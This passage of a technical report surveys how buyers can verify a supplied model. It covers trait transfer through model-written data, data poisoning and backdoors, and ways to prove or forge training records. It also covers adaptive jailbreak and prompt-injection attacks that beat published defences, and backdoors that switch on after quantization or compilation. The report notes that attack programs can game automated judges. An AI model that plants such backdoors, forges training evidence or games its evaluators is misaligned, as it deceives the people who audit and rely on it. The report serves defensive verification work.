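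A verifier who has seen a model misbehave can use influence estimates to look for the cause. This requires examples of the harmful behaviour for comparison, which a verifier who doesn't know what a backdoor does won't have.

### Traits passed on through model-generated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits that aren't mentioned in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal. The effect required the teacher and student to share the same base model.

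Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common method of training adapters. In their experiments, the effect generally grew and then shrank as they made the adapter larger, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 97.9% of answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in 0.9% with a different prompt. Without the training, the rate was 8.9%.

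Later experiments only partly support this. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) passed a trait to Google's Gemma 3 with adapters of every size they tried. They also did so by training all the weights, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared as training continued. Full training probably lowers the risk without removing it. Since many third parties distribute adapters, an effect confined to LoRA would still matter to their customers.

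In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a version that works between different model families. A teacher model, told to favour a target such as the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed every answer that referred to the target or showed detectable sentiment towards it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including GPT-4.1 when the teacher was Gemma 3. In some versions, the preference appeared only after a password.

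Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences on the data, and none consistently stopped the attack. The defences included spectral signatures, paraphrasing every answer with another model, and a language-model judge given a full description of the attack. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison chose correctly among five classes only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

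This attack needs a lot of poison. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This differs from what Souly and colleagues found, and it makes the attack unsuitable for someone who controls only a few web pages. The more likely attacker is someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning set or runs the model that wrote it. Because filters perform so badly against this attack, the verifier's best evidence is the record of which model wrote the data and under what instructions.

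### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

A verifier might test a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke and colleagues found that this test can miss poisoned data. In their experiments, poisoned examples that did little by themselves produced a backdoor when the training data also included clean examples of the same kind.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples alone | With clean examples |
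|---|---|---|
| Language model answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Language model adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Language model gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Image classifier labels other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the German experiment, a teacher told to speak only German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The clean data was 100,000 lists for other users, written without that instruction. The trained model answered Michael in German most of the time, but answered everyone else in English. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

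Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training can't tell which one goes with the trait. It mostly credits the task, because the task is the stronger feature, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

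L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, but adding completely unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

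This is the opposite of the stability attack on image classifiers, where clean data diluted the damage. The evidence is limited to two small language models and one small image classifier, all trained on poison the researchers made themselves, but it is enough reason not to rely on tests of a single batch. The verifier should test a model trained on the full mixture and be suspicious of any name, template or tag that appears in only one source's data.

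Removing such markers may also help. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from every example in the German experiment, the backdoor disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest standardising templates and tags before combining data from different sources, but have not yet tested this as a defence.

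## Verifying how the model was trained

A data record describes the data the supplier says it used to train the model. Before relying on an audit of that data, the verifier needs evidence that the delivered weights came from this data and the declared procedure, with nothing added.

The easiest evidence to produce is a signed statement. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that the supplier list the datasets, code, settings, hardware and hashed random seeds of a training run, then sign the list together with the hash of the finished model. The signature prevents anyone from attaching the list to a different model, but it doesn't show that the list is true, so the verifier also needs a way to detect false entries.

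### Why retraining and comparing fails

The obvious check is to repeat the training and compare the results. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes how this could work. The supplier puts the initial weights, the training algorithm, the order of the data and a hash of each data item into a hash tree, which reduces them all to one short hash but still lets anyone check a single item. The supplier signs that hash, and the verifier later checks the items against it, reruns the training and compares the final weights.

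This takes far too much computing power to do routinely. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government checking every model this way would need as much as all AI developers combined.

The comparison also fails for honest suppliers, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts that run in parallel. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), the order can change with the chip or the software, and sometimes between two runs on the same machine. The paper describes ways to make training exactly repeatable, such as software that fixes the order of operations. The supplier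 has to adopt these before training, and the verifier still has to pay for the rerun.

Short stretches of training are easier to check. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a few training steps, run from a known starting point on known data, can be reproduced apart from small rounding differences.

### Proof of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for checking training by replaying short segments of it. During training, the supplier saves checkpoints (intermediate copies of the weights) and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints, repeats the training in each from its first checkpoint, and compares the resulting weights with the next saved checkpoint.

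In the version of the test that Choi and colleagues use, W_{i−1} and W_i are the reported checkpoints and Ŵ_i is the verifier's own result. The segment passes if

‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [ ½ (‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖) ] < tolerance

The fraction's numerator is the disagreement between the two results, and its denominator is the average distance the weights moved. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for rounding differences in honest training, so small dishonest changes can also pass. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients instead and sets its tolerance from measurements of ordinary numerical variation.

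The supplier must not know in advance which segments the verifier will replay. Even then, the verifier will usually miss the false segments if there are only a few. In an example from Berghoff, the supplier lies about five of a run's 2,500 segments, and a verifier who replays 50 segments misses all five false ones about 90% of the time.

The supplier can also hide a lot of training in one false segment by reporting the usual number of steps but taking many more on poisoned data. When choosing which segments to check, a verifier might favour those in which the weights moved unusually far, but Berghoff notes that the supplier can falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out the jump.

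Proof of learning was meant for ownership disputes, in which a thief claims to have trained a stolen model. Jia and colleagues therefore defined dishonest spoofing as producing a false record with less computation than honest training. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described how to do this. The attacker invents a series of checkpoints, then uses the same kind of search that produces adversarial examples to slightly alter data items until a training step on them appears to lead from each checkpoint to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reviews such attacks and expresses doubt that one variant, in which the attacker trains honestly for a while and then covers the remaining distance in a single step, would work.

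Unlike a thief, a supplier hiding a backdoor has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend even more on a false record of it, so a scheme that only rules out cheap forgeries is not enough.

### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which they called proof of training data. This is a protocol that lets a supplier convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. It has to withstand any computationally feasible forgery, however much computation the forgery takes. They describe their own protocol as a set of practical tests and don't claim to have proved that it meets this goal.

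The protocol begins by taking the choice of random seed largely out of the supplier's hands. The seed is

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r )

where H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the data items, ∘ joins its inputs end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that lets the supplier run several experiments on the same data. A public generator turns s into the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document would completely change both. A supplier therefore can't design data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the data before it knows the weights. It also can't claim that training happened to start from the finished model.

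The next test uses a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in language models: a model temporarily overfits to the data it has just seen. For a data item d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

If the supplier trained on data d just before saving checkpoint W, M usually jumps at that checkpoint and then slowly declines. The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the data. With a 1% sample, the new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

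The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the supplier skipped. By definition, 10% of held-out items fall in the lowest tenth of jumps for held-out data, while items the model has just trained on rarely do. If 4% of a segment's items fall in that range, the supplier skipped at most about 40% of the segment (4% divided by 10%).

Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of false record on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters.

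| False record | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the model shows no memory of the earlier data |
| Contains invented checkpoints between two real ones | The model has not overfitted to the claimed data |
| Lists data that the supplier skipped | Too many items are in the lowest tenth |
| Omits data that the supplier added | Only a replay of the affected segment |

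The last row matters most for backdoors. The overfitting test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't have that data to test. Replaying a training segment exposed the 5% of extra text from GitHub that the researchers had added to it, but the verifier first has to choose the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also misses small direct edits to the weights.

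The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data is generated during training. Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach language models to refuse harmful requests, so the protocol may be unable to check the training most relevant to a jailbreak claim.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that does this for training. The supplier commits to the dataset and the model by publishing short fingerprints that it can't later change. It then proves that training on that dataset produced that model.

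To show how it trained the model, the supplier rewrites the training as a long list of arithmetic constraints and proves that it knows values satisfying all of them. Unlike spot replays, the proof covers every step, so a single invalid update makes it fail. Checking the proof is quick, and the verifier does not have to trust any hardware.

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 iterations, the length of the GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used, would take about six months.

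Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove because only a small adapter changes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours on one GPU. A newer system (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, 2025) takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but Xia and colleagues found no model size reported for it. The systems they measured also replace floating-point numbers with whole-number or fixed-point approximations, which changes the computation slightly.

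Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training by having the supplier prove only the finished model's score on a test. The supplier commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, which prevents the supplier from tuning the model to the test. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model. The protocol provides no evidence of where the weights came from.

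### Secure hardware

The isolated processors that could show an API customer which model is running can also be used for training. The finished model can then come with an attestation of who contributed the data and how the training program used it. Allen and colleagues suggest this for organisations, such as hospitals, that want to train a model together without showing each other their data. They consider it simpler than having each organisation train on its own data and then combining the results.

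The verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and how they manage the chip's keys. Allen and colleagues also warn that secrets can leak through side channels, such as timing or memory use, and that overheads are high when a program moves a lot of data. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current systems give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a particular concern when the suspect is the supplier, because the supplier may have the machine in its own building. The summary suggests enclosures that block or record tampering. It also describes current systems as generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

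### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, published in September, aim for something much cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof that still covers every update. A recording program runs alongside the training and produces a certificate. For each update, it does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the data batch and the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps).
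2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It calculates a random number from a hash of the record so far. This number selects the update for replay with probability p, which is 1% in most of the tests.
4. If the update is selected, the program repeats it using the declared code. It compares the weight fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
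5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and includes the hash of the previous record.

The last step links the updates in a chain, so nobody can later remove or alter one without breaking the links after it. The updates to replay are selected after the supplier has committed to the result, so the supplier can't choose to cheat only on updates that won't be replayed. An abandoned run counts as a failure, so the supplier can't keep restarting until it gets lucky.

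When the supplier releases a checkpoint, the program adds a hash of all the checkpoint's weights, which the verifier can check against the delivered file. The program also measures the size of the training code, because data hidden in the code could teach the model things that appear in no declared batch.

#### The chance of escaping replay

Suppose k of the n updates are invalid and the program replays each update with probability p, independently of the others. Each invalid update avoids replay with probability 1 − p, so the chance that none is replayed is

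(1 − p)^k

The total number of updates, n, makes no difference.

| Invalid updates (k) | Chance that none is replayed, p = 1% | Chance that none is replayed, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 250 | 8% | almost 0 |
| 500 | 0.7% | almost 0 |

Random replays protect much better against widespread tampering than against a single bad update. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. If a supplier secretly added one of these to each of 250 updates, and each update had a 1% chance of being replayed, all 250 updates would escape replay 8% of the time. But the documents contained only about 420,000 tokens, and a single batch in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run held 491,520. All 250 documents could therefore fit in one update, which would escape replay 99% of the time. Souly and colleagues placed their documents at random, so their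 main result doesn't show that one concentrated batch would create a lasting backdoor.

#### Weight sketches

Saving every weight at every step would slow training down too much, so the program saves a sketch. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns and hashes the result. A change δ to one row of weights leaves the sketch unchanged only if δQ = 0. If the row has 1,000 weights and Q has 100 columns, an attacker would have to change at least 101 of the weights to achieve this. The more weights the attacker changes, the more likely the check of one random weight is to select a changed one.

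However, this check adds little protection in a large model. For a change that the sketch can't see, the proved limit on the chance of escaping is

1 − p·G/N

per update (leaving aside the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography), where N is the number of weights and G is the smallest number that the attacker must have changed. If the attacker edits one row in a model with 100 million weights, G is 101, and even a replay would catch the edit only about once in a million times. The much better odds of (1 − p)^k apply to changes that a replay always exposes. Undeclared training data would normally be in this group, since it alters the sketch and the optimizer state. A carefully designed direct edit to the weights might not be.

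Liu and Sharma tried to make such an edit. They optimised a 100-million-parameter model to change its output on chosen malicious texts while keeping its output on training texts, and restricted the changes to directions that the sketch should miss. The sketch still detected every altered model they plotted, probably because of rounding in the arithmetic. This is encouraging, but they tested only one small model and one search method.

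#### Inclusion and exclusion queries

The program also hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in the training data. A verifier who has a text can hash it in the same way and search the certificate for the resulting hashes. The verifier can use this search to check that the supplier used the text (an inclusion query) or that the supplier didn't use it (an exclusion query).

Exclusion queries are especially useful for robustness claims. For example, a verifier can check that the supplier did not train on the jailbreak prompts in its own test set. The answer is only as reliable as the certificate, because an update that escaped the checks could contain text the search did not find. The search would also miss a reworded prompt, because it looks for exact sequences of tokens. And a verifier can't search for a poisoned document without knowing what it contains.

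#### Detection results and overhead

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They secretly added, removed or replaced training sequences, and replayed 1% of updates. The system almost always detected tampering at every level that earlier research had found sufficient for effective poisoning, and its detection rates closely matched the theory. The overfitting test of Choi and colleagues was much worse at detecting added data. But Liu and Sharma spread their attacks evenly over the run, which is the easiest pattern for random replays to detect.

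The system also almost always detected random changes to the weights. In another test, which changed only particular parts of the model, the changes it missed had almost no effect on the output.

For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A 30-day run would therefore take up to about 36 days, far less than it would with a zero-knowledge proof.

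#### The obfuscated program

The recording program runs on the supplier's machine and holds the signing keys. In the version that the security proof covers, a cryptographic proof would show that the program ran correctly. That is slow, so the practical version hides the keys in an obfuscated program. Liu and Sharma assume that the supplier can't forge this program's behaviour, copy its code or modify it without being noticed.

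All the practical results depend on this assumption. A supplier who extracted the keys could sign a certificate for a training run that never happened, so the odds of escaping replay would no longer matter. The recording program also runs in the same Python process as the supplier's code, and Liu and Sharma can protect that process only on a "best-effort" basis.

They asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to reverse-engineer the system and produce a valid but false certificate, and did not carry out a full professional security audit. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours, but a supplier with a valuable model to sell could try for much longer. Until specialists have seriously attacked the program, the certificate is strong evidence against careless or moderately skilled cheating but weaker evidence against cheating by a well-funded supplier.

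### Initial weights and randomness

The Training Witnesses proof covers the updates but not the initial weights and optimizer state. The verifier receives both, and Liu and Sharma assume that inspecting them would reveal any large amount of hidden information.

A model can have a backdoor even if its training run has a faultless certificate. The random-features backdoor, for example, enters only through the initial random weights, where no efficient test can detect it.

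The verifier therefore has to control the randomness or check where it came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the supplier proves that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers generates them jointly, with at least one of the servers honest. With two parties, joint generation can work like this:

1. The supplier chooses a random number and sends its hash.
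2. The verifier chooses another and sends it openly.
3. The supplier reveals its number, and the verifier checks the hash.
4. A public generator turns the combination of the two into the initial weights.

Neither side can steer the result, because each has to commit to a number before learning the other's. The supplier could refuse to continue if it dislikes the outcome, so the verifier should treat a refusal as a failure. Choi and colleagues' data-based seed doesn't require this exchange, but it lets the supplier try many seeds by changing r or making trivial edits to the data. The supplier can only find a useful seed by trial and error, which makes a carefully structured backdoor very unlikely.

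The same seed should also determine the order of the data and any random noise used in training. Choi and colleagues cite research in which an attacker steered a model just by reordering its data.

If the supplier fine-tuned a base model, the initial weights are the base model's, so a certificate for the fine-tuning does not verify how the base model's developer trained it.

### Harmful data and recipes

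Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the supplier followed the declared recipe on the declared data. If the data includes 250 poisoned documents and the supplier declares all of them, the proof is valid but the model may still have a backdoor. Berghoff states this limit and recommends a separate search for poisoned data.

The recipe itself can also be harmful. A supplier could declare a network that contains a circuit for checking digital signatures, or adversarial training with too small a budget to overcome a stability attack. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider verified training most useful when the customer writes the recipe and only rents the computing power. They consider it considerably harder to handle the case where the supplier also provides the expertise, and leave that problem open.

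A proof of training makes the data audit more useful, because without one the delivered model may have been trained on data other than the audited dataset. The proof also forces a supplier who wants to poison the model to put the poison in the declared data, where an auditor might find it, or to make an invalid update, which an auditor might catch by replaying it. If someone discovers a poisoned document years later, an inclusion query can show which models trained on it.

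### What suppliers have to disclose

Suppliers often regard their data, weights and training methods as trade secrets, and each kind of evidence exposes something different.

| Method | What the verifier sees | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Spot replays | Data, code and checkpoints for the replayed segments | Its own equipment |
| Choi and colleagues' full protocol | The whole training record | Its own equipment, and tests without a proof of security |
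| Zero-knowledge proof | The training procedure, but not the data or weights | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Secure hardware | A signed statement of what ran | The chip's maker and its physical protection |
| Training Witnesses | Initial and final weights, and fingerprints of the data | The obfuscated program |

Zero-knowledge proofs don't keep everything about training secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proof or its checking algorithm reveals the training procedure, which is often the trade secret. Training Witnesses keeps the procedure private, but anyone who can search the certificate can find out whether the supplier used a particular text. Some suppliers may object for copyright reasons alone.

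Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The supplier would give the verifier only hashes in advance and load the real data and weights inside the cluster. Lawfare describes a related demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, based on code that both sides could inspect. Unlike a human inspector, such code can be written to retain nothing beyond the agreed result.

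Few suppliers currently have a strong reason to accept these costs. Rules for the most powerful models often depend on how much computation went into training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) observe that enforcement still relies on developers' self-reports, and argue that zero-knowledge proofs could replace these even for the largest models. Liu and Sharma describe the proposal as a formal sketch that needs dedicated hardware, so buyers can't yet ask for such a proof. For now, they can request a jointly generated seed, saved checkpoints and the right to replay segments of their choice, as long as they do so before training begins.

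## Repeating the robustness tests independently

A verifier can test the finished model even if nobody kept a record of its training. The supplier's own results are a poor substitute, because the supplier chose the inputs and the attacks and may have tuned the model to both. An independent test goes roughly like this:

1. Write the claim in a form that a test could refute, such as "at least 70% accuracy under changes of up to 8/255, against an attacker who has the weights".
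2. Convert the model to the form in which it will run, and record the hashes of the result.
3. Collect new inputs that the supplier neither provided nor saw.
4. Attack the model with methods the supplier did not choose, including some built for this particular defence.
5. Count an input as a failure if any of the attacks works on it.
6. Break the results down by class, language or task.

The safest test inputs are those created after training ended, such as new photographs or prompts, and labeled by people the verifier hired. Models often do somewhat worse on new data even when their training was not compromised, so it helps to run the same tests on a comparison model of known origin. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can see every input the verifier sends, so the verifier should not reuse those inputs in later tests.

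AutoAttack uses the rule in step 5, which can change the result a lot. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 30% of inputs. Reporting only one of them gives a robust accuracy of 70%. But if they succeed on entirely different inputs, an attacker who tries both fools the model on 60% of them, and the robust accuracy is at most 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it.

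The breakdown in step 6 can reveal poison aimed at one class or subject. Huang and colleagues poisoned jailbreak classifiers, one of which blocked 95% of harmless questions mentioning ChatGPT but fewer than 12% of those mentioning Claude or Gemini.

### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. In a model with gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them, so the model resists the standard attacks and fails against others.

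Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that were claimed to be robust even against attackers with full access to the weights. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

They found three causes. Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. Others changed the input at random, so the gradient from one run was misleading in the next. The rest chained so many calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. A tester can often get around these problems with a smooth approximation of the step that has no usable gradient, or by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The inventors of one randomised defence had said that attacking it over a larger set of random choices was computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient cut its accuracy from 32.8% to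 0%.

Another of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Attack on the combined defence | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| The inventors' own direct attack | 80% |
| Adversarial examples made on a different model | 67% |
| Attack adapted to the encoding | 30% |

Adversarial training without the encoding left accuracy at 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The inventors' paper had already reported the 67% figure, which should have been a warning. An attacker who can use the model's own gradient has more information than one who borrows examples from another model, so the direct attack should do at least as well.

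Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of this kind:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- Attacks that don't use the model's gradient do better than attacks that do.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random changes find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger perturbation budget doesn't produce more successes.

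Each of these symptoms suggests that the attack isn't working properly and that the measured robustness is too high, but a test without them can still overstate robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these symptoms as proof that a defence was sound, although the list doesn't cover every case of masking.

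### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is final, using knowledge of how the defence works. If the supplier later changes the defence, the tester has to adapt the attack again.

Tests of language models often skip this step and use a fixed list of known attack prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) measured the difference on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

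| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions | – | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
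| PIGuard | Filters inputs with a separate classifier | – | 71% |

A fixed list of attack prompts overstates robustness because the prompts worked on some earlier model, and developers have since trained on them or on similar ones. A defence can learn to block those prompts and still fail against new attacks. Testers should also know how the defence works, since that knowledge raised the attack success rate against MELON by 19 percentage points.

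The automated attacks all worked by repeatedly proposing a prompt, scoring the response and revising the best attempts. One version gave an attacking model 160 tries at each test item, in 32 sessions of five. The figures therefore apply to an attacker who can make many attempts, and a service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests might do better in practice. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the figures can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks.

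People still found attacks that the programs missed. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because they were credited with a case if any one of them succeeded.

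A tester also has to check the automated judge that scores the attacks. The judge is also a model, and an attack program can learn to get high scores from it without producing the harmful behaviour. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) similarly reports that adaptive attacks broke all eight defences it examined.

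Adaptive testing used to require scarce experts, but AI agents can now do part of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether agents can break published defences for image classifiers on their own. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 attack methods and had them write better ones. Against a safety classifier from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Against Meta SecAlign, the new methods raised the success rate from 82% to 100%. *Claudini* argues that any defence should at least be tested with automated adaptive attacks. A supplier who reports only results on a fixed benchmark in late 2026 has left out a test that is fairly easy to run.

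### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and the verifier tests n inputs drawn at random from the same source. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

As with sampled data records, 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure raises that limit to about 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

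The limit applies only to inputs from that source. An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. Consider a backdoor whose trigger is three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000. A random draw of three tokens matches it with probability

(1/100,000)³ = 10⁻¹⁵

A random prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 1,000 places where the trigger could occur, which raises the probability to about 10⁻¹². Even with a million such prompts, the chance that any of them contains the trigger is only about one in a million. Real text isn't random, so a test that used it would almost immediately include a trigger such as "What is", which activated some of the malicious templates found on Hugging Face in November. But an attacker who wants to stay hidden will choose a rarer trigger.

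A few hundred images are enough to reveal a general loss of robustness as large as the one Tao and colleagues caused by poisoning, but these tests usually miss backdoors. An adaptive attack with access to the weights may happen to find a crude trigger that fits within its perturbation budget, but the cryptographic constructions show that this can't be relied on. Searching for the trigger itself is a separate kind of check.

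### Testing the model in its deployed form

Developers often test a model at full precision and quantize it afterwards. Quantization rounds each weight w to a multiple of some step s:

ŵ = s · round(w/s)

Quantization rounds a model's weights. With a step of 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore become the same quantized model, even though they may behave differently. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* and point out that an attacker can publish a well-behaved model whose quantized version is malicious.

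Two groups have built such models. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) targeted GGUF files and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded against the models. Dardini and colleagues targeted translation from English to Ukrainian and measured how often the model swapped the military terms for "friend" and "enemy".

| Model | Measure | Full precision | After 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
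| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Jailbreaks that worked | 4.3% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Jailbreaks that worked | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Jailbreaks that worked | 8.0% | 93.7% |
| NLLB-200 | Friend and enemy swapped | 0% | 82.3% |
| M2M100 | Friend and enemy swapped | 0% | 85.0% |

The untampered 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a jailbreak rate of 20.0%, so the tampered model looked like an improvement at full precision. When the tampered model was quantized, its score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 46.5% to 45.4%.

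This kind of backdoor is easy to find because quantization triggers it, so the prompt needs no special content. Dardini and colleagues note that testing the exact quantized model would have exposed the behaviour in all their experiments, with no extra training. Doing so only requires running the same tests once more. The effects are so large that a short run would be enough. Of 20 jailbreak prompts, about one would succeed on the full-precision Llama model and about 18 on the quantized one.

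Each format needs its own test. Egashira and colleagues made models that misbehaved in nine GGUF formats at once, but other attacks are more selective. An attack that Dardini and colleagues designed for 8-bit quantization of NLLB-200 swapped 84% of the terms in that format, 46% in one 4-bit format and only 5% in two others. These were single runs on models with about a billion parameters and artificial military messages, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. But the differences between 4-bit formats show that "4-bit" is too vague to identify which format was tested.

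Egashira and colleagues also tried adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization. In their test, this restored the security of the generated code to its original level, but the right amount of noise differed between models, and too much made the model worse.

Ordinary quantization seems much less dangerous. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a systematic study in which 4-bit quantization largely preserved the trustworthiness of models that nobody had tampered with, although good scores on harmless tasks could hide the remaining risks. The paper also describes attacks on the quantization tool itself, so a verifier who quantizes the model should check where both the tool and the model came from.

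#### Compilation

Compilation is harder to check. A compiler translates a model into fast code for a particular chip and may change the order of the arithmetic, which slightly changes the rounding. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested three compilers and found that the resulting differences in output were tiny and didn't change any prediction on the sampled images.

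Chen and colleagues then built image classifiers that amplified these differences when a trigger was present. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After the official, unmodified software compiled the classifiers, the trigger worked 96% to 100% of the time. On ordinary images, the compiled and uncompiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time.

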